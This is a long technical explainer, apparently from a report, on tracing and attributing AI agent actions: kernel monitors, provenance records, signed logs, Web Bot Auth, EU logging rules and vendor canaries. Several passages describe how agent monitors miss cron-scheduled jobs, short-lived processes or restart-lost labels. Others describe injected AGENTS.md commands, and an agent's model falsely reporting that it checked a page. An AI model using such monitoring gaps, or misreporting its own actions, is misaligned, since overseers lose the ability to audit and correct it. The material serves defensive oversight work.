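King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected both a system-call trace and the agent's transcript for 4,047 agent runs, some of them under attack. Detection programs generally did better with both records than with either alone, because each record showed kinds of attack that were hard to see in the other.

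### Jobs that start after the agent has finished

Scheduled jobs defeat the kind of matching that AgentSight does. For example, an attacker could trick an agent into writing a script and scheduling it with cron, the Linux program that starts jobs at set times. An hour later, cron would run the script, giving the attacker remote control of the machine. The new process would descend from cron, not from the agent runtime, and would start far more than half a second after the agent scheduled it.

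Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on *AgentLoupe*, a monitor that attaches labels to files. AgentLoupe numbers each new, independent prompt and labels the thread that sent it with that number. Child processes inherit the label. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label too, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. Network connections can also carry labels. When cron opened the script in the test, the label identified the request that had produced the script.

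In a second test, one agent session planted a command in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and ran the command while handling an ordinary request. The label on the file linked the two sessions, which had no common ancestor process.

Labels add more running time than simple matching. On the same machine and tasks, AgentLoupe added between 4.5% and 8.0% to the running time, and AgentSight between 1.7% and 4.5%. Labels can also spread too far. A process that opens one labelled file takes on its label and passes it to everything it writes afterwards, so unrelated activity can appear to be the agent's work. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new number at each independent prompt and keeping only a cross-reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels produce false links or miss true ones.

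*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in a similar way but does not read the model's traffic, so it can link a process to an agent but not to a particular prompt. In one test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program read it later. Agent-Warden recovered the full chain in all 120 runs, across two types of processor and two ways of storing the labels. It added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time.

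Agent-Warden's labels disappear when the machine restarts, and may disappear earlier if the kernel runs short of memory. A weekly job can therefore outlast the label that links it to its agent. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, and its tests did not include a restart. As a simpler precaution, the deployer can require agents to schedule jobs only through a tool that records the agent instance with each job.

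### Shared workers and short-lived processes

Some companies keep a pool of worker processes running and give each worker whatever task comes next. A worker's ancestry leads to the program that manages the pool, so it doesn't show which agent sent the task. To match a worker's actions to tasks, an engineer needs the worker's log of when it started and finished each one. If the worker handles several tasks at once, their times overlap, so the log has to record the task with every action.

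King and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each agent run a new container with its own monitor. In a test of 30 runs, three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong run's log. This is strong evidence for the arrangement, but only deployers who can adopt it will benefit. They exclude agents started directly on a shared machine, long-running agents already active when monitoring began, and agents built into code editors or desktop applications.

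Monitors that check what is running at intervals can miss short-lived processes. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested a monitor that can work this way. It detected a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, but never when it checked every 500 milliseconds. The monitoring also added between 62% and 409% to the running time of tasks that used many files and processes.

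If a process is missing from the record, an investigator can blame the wrong one. ExecWeave links a tool call to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits, and leaves the link blank if several do. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one that looked similar, ExecWeave linked the tool call to the wrong process.

Kernel tracing detects process starts without waiting for the next check, but it can lose records when there are too many to write. Houssel and colleagues tested four tools that build a graph of events from kernel records, and these lost 90% or more of the events in most tests. A fifth tool, eAudit, lost none, but it writes a plain stream of events, so the graph has to be built later. An engineer should check whether the monitor was dropping records at the time before concluding that the only matching process is responsible.

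Short-lived containers are also hard to link to an agent. A pod may exist for only a few seconds, and Kubernetes can delete its own record of the pod soon afterwards. The audit log will still contain the pod's UID, but nobody can tell which agent the pod belonged to unless the deployer has saved the launch record elsewhere.

### Commands on other machines, and clocks that disagree

Tracing on one machine ends at that machine's network connections. In the freight company's original arrangement, with the runtime in Frankfurt and the sandbox in Brazil, a trace in Frankfurt shows only that the runtime contacted the sandbox provider. The process that floods the carrier's website runs in Brazil, and its ancestry ends at the program that started the sandbox.

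To connect a tool call to the process it starts, the runtime has to send an identifier with each command, such as the tool call's number, and the sandbox has to log it next to the process. Wong and Chen point out that the same limit applies to calls to a hosted model or a remote tool. Local evidence establishes that the call took place, and the rest has to come from the remote system's records.

Without a shared identifier, engineers tend to fall back on comparing times. If the clock in Brazil is two seconds slow, the process there will appear to have started before the model output that triggered it. AWS's sample audit entries also give times in whole seconds, which is too coarse for AgentSight's window of half a second or less. An engineer can estimate the difference between two clocks from an event that both machines logged, such as the opening of a connection. Even so, comparing times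 is more useful for narrowing a search than for proving a link between a process and an agent.

### From the virtual machine to a building

The freight company can look up which region and zone its virtual machine is in. A zone is a part of a region that consists of one or more data centers. The company cannot see which physical host the machine runs on or which building that host is in.

The provider can identify the physical host because its scheduler, which assigns virtual machines to hosts, has to track where each one is. An engineer at the provider would look up the host that held "worker-3" at 02:14 and then find that host in the company's hardware inventory. AWS keeps a central inventory that tracks the owner, location, status and maintenance of its hardware. The customer has to trust the provider's answer unless it can use an independent check based on timing or hardware.

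The time of the lookup matters because a virtual machine can move between hosts. When a host needs planned maintenance, Google Cloud can move a running virtual machine to another host without restarting it, which is called live migration. According to Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events*, the new host is in the same zone, and the virtual machine keeps its network addresses, metadata, storage and application state. The agent continues its task, and its own logs may not show the move.

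If the freight company's machine had moved at 03:00, an engineer who checked the current host the next morning would examine the wrong server. Google Cloud records each migration in a log that the customer can read, so the customer can at least tell the provider which period to look up. The machine stays in the same zone when it migrates, but it may change buildings if the zone has more than one.

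Serverless functions make the machine even harder for the customer to identify. The customer supplies code, and the provider chooses a machine to run it when a request arrives, so two calls to the same function may run on different machines. When a function makes a request, AWS's audit log can identify which function in the customer's account received the credentials, but not which machine ran it. To find the machine, the provider would need to have recorded where it ran that call and kept the record long after the call finished.

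An agent's model can run in a different place from its runtime. The runtime can stay on one host in Frankfurt while the provider sends each model call to whichever region has capacity, as in the call from Zurich that AWS processed in Spain. An accurate account of where an agent ran therefore includes the runtime's host, the region that processed each model call, and the location of any remote sandbox where commands ran.

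### Finding agents that nobody registered

All of this assumes that somebody recorded the agent at launch. Employees also start agents without telling anyone, and a company then has to find those agents from the traces they leave.

Cloud inventories are the easiest place to start. Microsoft's security guidance lists tools for searching what a company runs on Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, and the AWS tool can also list the applications installed on a virtual machine. A search for well-known agent runtimes will find some agents. But an agent is ordinary code, so one an employee wrote will look like any other function or container. Inventories also leave out accounts the company does not know about and laptops it does not manage. Laptops matter because an agent running on one inherits all of its user's permissions, as AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* warns.

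AgentSight has a "discover" command that scans a computer and lists the agents installed on it. Somebody has to run it on every machine, though, and an installed agent may never have been used.

Network traffic gives better evidence of use. If a virtual machine connects to a model vendor's API every few seconds through the night, it may well be running an agent. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* recommends sending all model traffic through the company's own gateway and blocking direct connections. The gateway can then log which program made each call, so an unregistered agent either appears in the log or stops working. Tigera sells network security software, but the advice doesn't depend on its products.

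Programs that are not agents also call models. A translation feature in a web shop, for example, may use the same API and never run a command. To tell agents from other programs, the gateway can check whether the requests offer the model any tools and whether the program sends back the tools' results. Traffic monitoring misses agents that use a model on the same machine, run on laptops outside the company's network, or run entirely on a vendor's service. It can also miss agents that reach their model through another company's product, because the traffic goes to that product's address.

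Billing records can reveal some unregistered agents. A charge from a model vendor that can't be matched to a registered agent is a good reason to investigate, and so is the rental of a machine with graphics processors, which may be running a downloaded model. But bills often arrive weeks later and may show only a total for an account or key. They don't cover free services, agents that employees pay for themselves, or agents that run on computers the company already owns. If an unregistered agent shares a registered agent's key, the only sign on the bill is a larger charge for that key.

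Each method misses different agents, so comparing their results is more useful than relying on one. A company that rents its models through AWS can start by listing every role that called a model in the past month and removing those of registered agents. Somebody then has to find the owner of each remaining role. The list won't include an agent that an employee runs at home on a personal laptop with a personal subscription, even if the agent is working with the company's files.

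## Recording what an agent did so that others can check it

Kernel traces and launch records can link a network connection to one run of the price agent. They don't show which web page the model had read before it generated the command, or what the agent did with the response. For that, an investigator needs a provenance record, a structured account of which agent did what, with which inputs, on whose authority and with what result. The carrier in Chile may also want to see this record, but it has little reason to trust a file that the freight company could have edited.

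### Entities, activities and agents

The usual starting point is PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three main classes. An entity is a thing, usually a piece of data such as a web page or a price list. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity. The price agent and Ana Keller, the manager who launched it, are both agents in PROV's terms.

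Most of the named relations between these items point from a result back to its source. A price list "wasGeneratedBy" the activity that saved it, and that activity "used" the model's reply. "wasAssociatedWith" links an activity to the agent responsible for it, and "wasAttributedTo" links an entity to the agent responsible for it. "wasInformedBy" links an activity to an earlier one whose output it used. "actedOnBehalfOf" links an agent to the one that delegated work to it, for example the price agent to Ana.

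PROV has no special classes for prompts or model calls, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. A model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response. A tool call is also an activity, and "wasInformedBy" links it to the model calls that informed it. The agent's decisions are entities, so later steps can use them like any other data. The same graph includes ordinary computing tasks and the machine, processor core or graphics chip that ran each one.

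### The record of one short task

Suppose Ana asks for the price of shipping a container from Hamburg to Valparaíso. The runtime in Frankfurt starts run-21, which calls the model twice and uses two tools. The record has eleven items.

| Item | Class | Content | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Agent | Ana Keller, manager | None |
| R21 | Agent | price-agent/run-21 | Acts on behalf of Ana |
| D1 | Entity | The task, in Ana's words | From Ana |
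| M1 | Activity | Model call, 09:00:02, Sweden | R21 responsible; used D1 |
| D2 | Entity | Reply: open the carrier's price page | From M1 |
| T1 | Activity | Tool call, 09:00:05, Brazil: fetch the page | R21 responsible; informed by M1; used D2 |
| D3 | Entity | The page as it arrived, showing USD 3,250 | From T1 |
| M2 | Activity | Model call, 09:00:07, Sweden | R21 responsible; used D1, D2 and D3 |
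| D4 | Entity | Reply: save the price as USD 2,350 | From M2 |
| T2 | Activity | Tool call, 09:00:09, Frankfurt: save the price | R21 responsible; informed by M2; used D4 |
| D5 | Entity | Price list entry: Valparaíso, USD 2,350 | From T2 |

The saved price is wrong. An engineer who starts at D5 can follow the links back through T2, D4 and M2 to D3, where the carrier's page shows the right figure, so the second model call introduced the mistake. The engineer could also follow the links forward from D5 to find every customer quote that used the wrong price, if the company recorded those quotes in the same way.

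The record doesn't show why the model wrote 2,350. The model may have swapped two digits or produced a figure unrelated to the page. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes data that influenced a step from evidence that supports it. M2 used D3, but D3 contradicts D4. PROV has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts" because these depend on what the two items mean. A person or another model has to judge them afterwards.

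### PROV-AGENT across edge, cloud and supercomputer

Souza and colleagues built PROV-AGENT into Flowcept, an open-source system for collecting provenance. A programmer adds one line above each tool's code, and Flowcept saves the inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs. A wrapper around the model does the same for prompts and responses.

They tried it on a workflow modelled on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors at the printer (the "edge" of the network) collect data on each layer of metal. A supercomputer then simulates the possible settings for the next layer and scores them. An agent sends the scores to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model in the cloud, and chooses a setting. Each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice can affect the rest of the print, which may have thousands of layers.

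The evaluation consisted of five example questions:

- Which data led to a given decision, back to the first sensor reading?
- What did the agent decide at layer 2, from which options and for what reasons?
- Which prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
- How did one decision affect later steps?
- Where did an error start, and how far did it spread?

The graph could answer all five queries, including across sites. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the queries ran on an imitation of the planned workflow. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and give no figures for added running time or missing records. It shows that the format can express the right questions, but not how well it would work on a busy system.

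### The fields a record needs

An audit log can meet a reasonable standard and still not record the cause of an incident. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues on agent authentication lists the minimum contents of an audit log, and *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) turns that list into a signed format. The list covers the authenticated agent, the user or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision to allow it. It also includes the time, a number that links entries about the same request, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later revocation.

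The list omits what the agent read and the responses it received, so a log could include every listed item and still not record a web page that hijacked the agent.

Many engineers already collect part of this with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through several programs. It records timed operations, called spans, and groups the spans of one request into a trace. The table compares the three formats, using OpenTelemetry's AI conventions as of 2025.

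| Question | What to record | PROV-AGENT | OpenTelemetry | Munoz's signed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Identifier of the instance | Agent's ID and name | Agent's ID and name | Workload identifier |
| On whose authority? | The user and any agents in between | Person or organisation behind the whole project | No field specific to delegation | Optional field, empty in the reference software |
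| With what input? | Prompts, pages and files, or their hashes | Prompt and tool inputs | Prompt, if switched on | Hash of the request |
| Which action? | Tool and arguments | Tool call and arguments | Tool name and call number | Action, resource and decision |
| With what result? | Output or its hash | Output, with links to later steps | Reply, if switched on; errors | Hash of the request as sent, without the reply |
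| Where? | Machine and region | Machine, processor and site | Machine and region, if configured | No field |

OpenTelemetry is the easiest of the three to adopt, and its trace number can serve as the shared identifier that links the runtime's log in Frankfurt to the sandbox's log in Brazil. But a span normally records which operation started it, not which data it used. In run-21, OpenTelemetry would show that T1 finished before M2 began, but not that M2 read the page from T1. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, which is enough for finding slow software but leaves an incomplete record of what an agent did.

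Hashes save space and keep contents out of the log, but a hash of the carrier's page is useful only if somebody still has the page. If the carrier changes its prices the next day and nobody saved a copy, the hash cannot show what the agent read.

### Making later changes visible

Suppose the freight company loses money on the wrong price and wants to blame the carrier. It could edit D3 so that the carrier's page appears to have shown USD 2,350. Nobody outside the company would notice the change in an ordinary log.

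A hash chain makes the edit detectable. Each record includes the hash of the record before it:

hash of record *n* = H(contents of record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function. If the company edits record 500, that record's hash no longer matches the value inside record 501. The company could then quickly recalculate record 501 and every record after it. But it cannot change a hash that somebody else already holds, so a carrier that has the hash of record 900 can detect a change to any of the first 900 records. Signing the records keeps outsiders from rewriting the chain, but it does not stop the company, which has the key.

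*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes two further ways to cheat. The company can cut off the end of the chain, and the remaining records will still form a valid, shorter chain. Only a signed note of a hash from the missing part, called a checkpoint, would expose the cut, and the company can withhold that too. It can also keep two chains and show one to the carrier and the other to a court. Each would pass every check until somebody compared them.

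Chains are also awkward to share. Toraman requires the complete chain, starting with its first record, so the company would have to hand over the records of all its other tasks to prove what happened in one.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. With eight records, a verifier who holds the root and wants to check record 3 needs three more hashes:

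1. The verifier hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of record 4.
2. The verifier combines that with the joint hash of records 1 and 2.
3. The verifier combines that with the joint hash of records 5 to 8, and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, record 3 was in the log when the software calculated the root. The verifier has seen none of the other seven records.

Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it, and the proof needs one hash for each halving until a single hash is left. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one more hash. With a simple chain for the same log, linking the first record's hash to the latest one would take 1,048,575 steps.

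The verifier still has to get the root from somewhere other than the company. A transparency service can provide it. This is a log run by a third party that accepts signed statements and returns signed proof that it has registered them. The IETF published an architecture for such services, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), in June 2026. Registration alone does not rule out two versions of the log. As Toraman notes, somebody also has to monitor the service and check that each new root extends the previous one. A Merkle tree also allows short proofs that this is the case.

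### Records that were wrong from the start

None of this shows that a record was true or complete when it was written. If the runtime wrongly logs the price on the carrier's page as USD 2,350, the false entry still gets a valid hash, signature and place in the tree. If the runtime never logs a tool call, the numbering has no gap, because only records that exist get numbers. The recorded time may also be false. Toraman's format lets the signer choose it, and a chain can be valid even if its times run backwards.

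Registering a record promptly with a third party helps establish when it was made, because the record must have existed by the time it was registered. It also gives the deployer less opportunity to falsify the record. A company that registers its records every minute has to falsify them almost as they are created, instead of having the weeks that monthly registration would give it to work out which version it needs.

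Toraman also separates three claims that people may read into a signed record of an action: that a named person approved this exact action beforehand, that the receiving system reported success, and that the intended effect happened. The proposed receipt establishes none of them. Its "EXECUTED" label means only that the agent's side sent the request or tried to. If the price agent tried to book a container, a valid receipt could exist even if the carrier rejected the booking.

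### Who writes the record

The agent's own account is the weakest evidence of what it did. At the end of run-21, the model might falsely write "I checked the carrier's page and saved the correct price". Wang and colleagues call such records "declared" and rank them below records that the runtime produces automatically. They apply the same caution to the reasoning the model writes, because the model may cite a page it did not use or act on one it never mentions. An attacker can also plant an instruction for the model to leave something out.

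The runtime's log is better than the model's own account, because the runtime records a tool call whether or not the model mentions it. A record from the tool or the host machine can show more of what happened after the call, such as the connections made by a script that returned only "done". Both records are independent of the model, but they may belong to the deployer, who could then edit them or switch them off.

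Neither the model nor the freight company can alter the carrier's server log, which shows that a request for the price page arrived at 09:00:05 and which price the server returned. If the log agreed with the original record, it would settle the dispute over D3. But the carrier has its own interests and might edit its log to avoid blame. Evidence is therefore most convincing when two parties' records agree even though each party would gain from contradicting the other.

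*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format that lets the caller add its signature to the receipt for a tool call, so that both sides commit to the same account of who called what and whether it succeeded. The caller's signature is optional, so a caller with something to hide can leave it out. The receipt identifies inputs and outputs without revealing them.

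Independent parties also need a way to confirm that their records describe the same action. A shared request number works if both sides log it. Toraman points to a hash of the action's details as another method, but two programs that format the same details differently will produce different hashes. If a verifier can't determine how the other side calculated its hash, it should report that the comparison is inconclusive, not that the records disagree.

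### The drafts on signed records

At least six proposals for signed records of agent actions appeared at the IETF between February and August 2026. They differ on what to sign and who should keep the records.

| Draft | What it records | Particular feature |
|---|---|---|
| Nennemann (2026), *Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows* | Each task | Links to the tasks before it |
| *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) | The decision to allow or refuse a tool call | Verifiers can check it offline |
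| Emirdag (2026), *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* | Important actions | An independent custodian keeps the evidence |
| xkumakichi | Each tool call | The caller can sign too |
| Munoz | Permission, and then the request as sent | Hashes show whether the two match |
| Toraman | Each action that passes a control point | Strict limits on what a receipt can prove |

Emirdag argues most directly for having an outside party keep the audit logs, because the party running the agent can alter its own. Munoz addresses a different risk, that the agent gets approval for one request and sends another. The first record contains a hash of the approved request, and the second contains a hash of what the agent's side sent, so a verifier can compare the two hashes.

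Neither reference implementation yet does everything its specification describes. Munoz's does not fill in the user the agent acts for, so the record lacks the link to Ana. Toraman's does not yet add the fields that a transparency service requires, so a service may refuse its receipts.

These are proposals that an individual can submit without anyone's approval. Nennemann's lapsed in August. Two others, by Toraman and Munoz, are still active, but no working group backs them. A company that wants signed records now can get most of the benefit from any of these designs if it sends its hashes to an outside party, though it will probably have to convert the records later.

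Wang and colleagues compared tracing systems, including PROV-AGENT, and found no mention of signing, tamper evidence or attestation in the systems' descriptions. They also found that none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in their survey tests the whole chain from an agent's inputs to its final result. Their selection was not exhaustive, but the findings suggest that researchers have worked much harder on what to record than on how to protect the records.

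### From a record to a share of the blame

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that harm often comes from combining parts that each passed their own safety review, so no party can be held to account without evidence of how the parts interacted. They therefore want records that not only reconstruct events but also measure each party's contribution, tie that measurement to verified events, and are available early enough for someone to intervene.

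They define a party's contribution to a harm as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had that party's decisions been neutralised)

Suppose the chance of a contract leak was 60% with a certain tool installed and would have been 15% without it. The toolmaker's contribution is then 45 percentage points. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

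The second probability is hard to obtain because nobody can observe a run that did not happen. Hu and colleagues call the measure a theoretical anchor and suggest approximating it by replaying runs with one part removed. Even a perfect replay would miss duplicate causes. If each of two tools would have leaked the contracts on its own, removing either one changes nothing, so both toolmakers get a contribution of zero.

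Their experiments address an easier problem, predicting from the early steps of a run whether an agent will fail. In tests on four benchmarks, monitors trained for this did much better than chance and better than a language model without special training. On a web-browsing benchmark, one warning sign was a search query that didn't fit the task. It carried an estimated failure risk of 0.51 and typically appeared a quarter of the way through the run.

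This supports keeping records that software can read while the agent is working, since a warning then leaves time to stop the agent. The evidence for assigning blame is much weaker. Hu and colleagues attribute the bad search query to a skill developer who failed to limit searches, but the monitor detected only the query, which the model could have chosen without any fault in the skill.

They also consider the objection that detailed records cost money, favour large companies and slow down useful systems. They answer that lack of trust holds back adoption more than the cost of records does, citing research on self-driving cars. That may be right for agents that handle medical or financial decisions. For an agent that reads public prices, the cost of recording every influence could easily exceed the harm it might do. They are also wrong that responsibility can rest only on a complete record,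 because courts and investigators regularly assign blame from partial evidence.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, which reproduces the text, the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on sale, and let its users monitor its operation.

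Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. A provider is broadly the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. *Record Keeping*, a guide to the Act, gives the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26(6). Other law, especially on personal data, can change these periods.

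These duties cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. A price-comparison agent would normally be in neither group, but an agent that the freight company used to screen job applicants would probably fall under Annex III.

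None of the three duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three articles. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Older compliance guides may still give the original date for Annex III systems, August 2, 2026.

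The Act is much less specific than the technical proposals about what a log must contain. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use took place, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 states what the logs are for but doesn't list the fields they must include. It does not require hash chains, signatures or an outside custodian, so a log that its owner can edit may still comply.

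The six-month retention period could also surprise companies that build on rented models. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default. A company that builds a hiring agent on such a model is usually the provider of that agent, and it has to save the prompts and replies itself because the model vendor may no longer have them when somebody challenges a decision four months later.

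## Tracing an unknown agent back to the account behind it

The carrier in Chile has none of the freight company's records, only a flood of requests from an address in Brazil. The model vendor's logs could identify the account behind the requests, but the carrier doesn't know which vendor to ask or what the vendor should search for.

### Agents that sign their requests

Some agents identify themselves. Web Bot Auth is a method for signing an agent's web requests so that a site can check where they come from. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the rules. Meunier and Major are engineers at Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, and Google. An IETF working group adopted their draft in September 2026.

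Until now, sites have mostly relied on two weaker signs. One is the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser or bot and that anyone can copy. The other is the list of network addresses that some companies publish for their bots. But when a bot runs on a cloud platform, its company only rents the address from the platform, so little ties the address to that company.

A signed request has three extra headers, short fields sent with it. The programmer Simon Willison noticed them in August 2025 in a request from ChatGPT's agent, whose user-agent string looked like an ordinary Chrome browser's.

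| Header | What it held | What the site uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The domain chatgpt.com | Finding the public keys |
| Signature-Input | The signed parts of the request (site, method, path and the header above), a key ID, and a start and end time one hour apart | Choosing the key and rebuilding the signed text |
| Signature | The signature itself | Checking it against the key |

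The site, or a security company working for it, then does four things:

1. It fetches the domain's public keys over an encrypted connection, from a fixed location that the standard reserves for them. If it has a recent copy, it uses that.
2. It picks the key whose ID appears in the Signature-Input header.
3. It checks the signature against the listed parts of the request as they arrived.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

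If all this succeeds, whoever signed those parts of the request has a private key that matches a public key chatgpt.com publishes. Until the site has the public keys, the domain is only a claim, because the sender can write any domain in the header.

A valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major also warn that if a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who captures it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires, so they recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A stolen key is harder to deal with, because even after its owner removes it from the published list, sites that saved the list will accept the key until they refresh their copies. A signature also doesn't show that an AI model is involved, since a plain script can use an authenticated agent identity too, as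 *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

For the carrier, the larger gap is between the agent and its user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control the agent. The signature leads to OpenAI, and many customers share it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports a partial fix, a Hashed User ID that now lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without learning who the person is. Web Bot Auth itself still has no format for showing who delegated a task to the agent, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a paper on how sites could set terms for agents.

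Signing would work much better if the freight company signed its agent's requests with its own key. The carrier would find the company's domain in its log and could ask the company to stop the agent the same morning.

### Why a missing signature proves nothing

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a site could check. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

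Google has since started, and it published instructions for sites in May 2026, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* (2026) reported. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says the company signs only some requests from its Google-Agent, and advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT's cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, four companies that protect or host websites (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel) check these signatures automatically, so their customers don't have to write their own code to do so.

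Most web requests are unsigned, including nearly all those that people send from their own browsers. Meunier and Major conclude that a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a bot, a human or someone trying to hide. Google, for example, signs only some of the requests from the same agent. A site that blocked all unsigned requests would turn away most of its human visitors.

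The method is meant for honest deployers who want sites to recognise them. Someone running a scam can leave out the signature or sign under a new domain each week. Researchers are also trying to recognise agents that don't declare themselves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a framework for fingerprinting web agents. A fingerprint may suggest which product visited a site, but the carrier would still have to find the right customer among everyone who uses that product.

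### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

Partly in response to the Hugging Face intrusion, Chocron and colleagues propose a tracing method that needs no help from the agent or its deployer. The method places distinctive signals, called canaries, in content that the agent will read. The agent's runtime passes this content to the model, so the canary appears in the vendor's log next to an account number.

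The injured party does not run the search itself. An authorised party does so on its behalf, such as a police unit, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. Vendors have to be able to authenticate this party, and they record and limit its requests. For the carrier, it could be the company that protects its website. The search might go as follows:

1. **Plant the canaries.** The authorised party works out what the agent reads and makes a list of signals that would look natural there. It picks some at random, keeps the choice secret and puts them in the content. Here it needs only one, the made-up reference number "VLP-7Q4M2K" on the booking site's error page.
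2. **Note the time.** The site's log shows that the agent fetched the error page at 14:02:10.
3. **Ask the vendors.** The authorised party sends every participating vendor the canaries, a narrow time window (say 14:01:40 to 14:02:40) and the number of canaries that must match.
4. **Search the logs.** Each vendor checks the sessions that were active in the window and ranks those with enough matches. The authorised party sees nothing from unrelated sessions.
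5. **Act on the result.** The vendor can warn, slow down or suspend the account, or give the candidates to the authorised party for further investigation or legal process.

The time window has to be wide enough to allow for queueing delays and clock differences. Keeping it narrow reduces the computation needed, because the search depends on how many sessions were active then rather than on the size of the whole log.

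Planting a canary is easy when the agent accepts messages or phone calls, because the authorised party can contact it directly. Otherwise someone has to predict where the agent will go next. The price agent keeps returning to the same booking page, so the carrier knows where to put the canary. An intruder working through a company's servers is less predictable, so the authorised party has to leave canaries in several likely places, each with an alarm that records when something reads it. A canary left in the wrong place produces no evidence, but it doesn't implicate anyone either.

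The method can fail even when the agent finds the canary. If a script in the Brazilian sandbox keeps retrying without passing the error page back to the model, the reference number never reaches the vendor. The vendor also has to search the text of its calls for that number, which it can't do if the customer has chosen a mode in which nobody keeps the text.

### Lexical and semantic canaries

A lexical canary is a distinctive sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), such as the reference number on the error page or an unusual file or product name. The vendor finds it by searching for the same sequence, sometimes after removing small differences in form.

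Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough passage can serve as a lexical canary if it is unique within the search window. This could help trace agents after an incident is over. If the carrier's site gives every visitor a different error number, those numbers already work as canaries, and the carrier can send them to the vendors afterwards, provided the vendors still have the logs.

An exact sequence may not reach the model intact, even when nobody is trying to hide. A voice agent may mishear a reference number, and a browsing agent may summarise the page before the model sees it. A semantic canary avoids this problem because it is identified by its meaning, style, behaviour, function or structure, so its wording can vary. It could be a caller's mood or way of framing a problem, or a web page's purpose or layout. The vendor detects it with a classifier, a program trained to recognise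 such properties in the text or in the model's internal activity.

An angry caller is easy to detect but doesn't identify a session, because many callers are angry. The method therefore uses a combination. The authorised party plants *k* canaries, and the vendor reports a session if it finds at least *m* of them:

match if (number of planted canaries found in the session) ≥ *m*

If each of five properties appears independently in 10% of unrelated sessions, the chance that an unrelated session has at least four of them is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046, or about 1 in 2,200. In practice, false matches are more common than this because properties tend to occur together. A page that reads like a government site, for example, is also likely to have a formal style and a lot of navigation. The false-match rate therefore has to be measured in tests on real or realistic content.

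Keeping the choice secret makes the combination harder to guess, because there are 142,506 ways to choose five properties from a list of 30. Chocron and colleagues checked each candidate property against 500 ordinary items and dropped any that were very rare or very common, so that no single property would stand out.

### Tests on conversations, web pages and hacking agents

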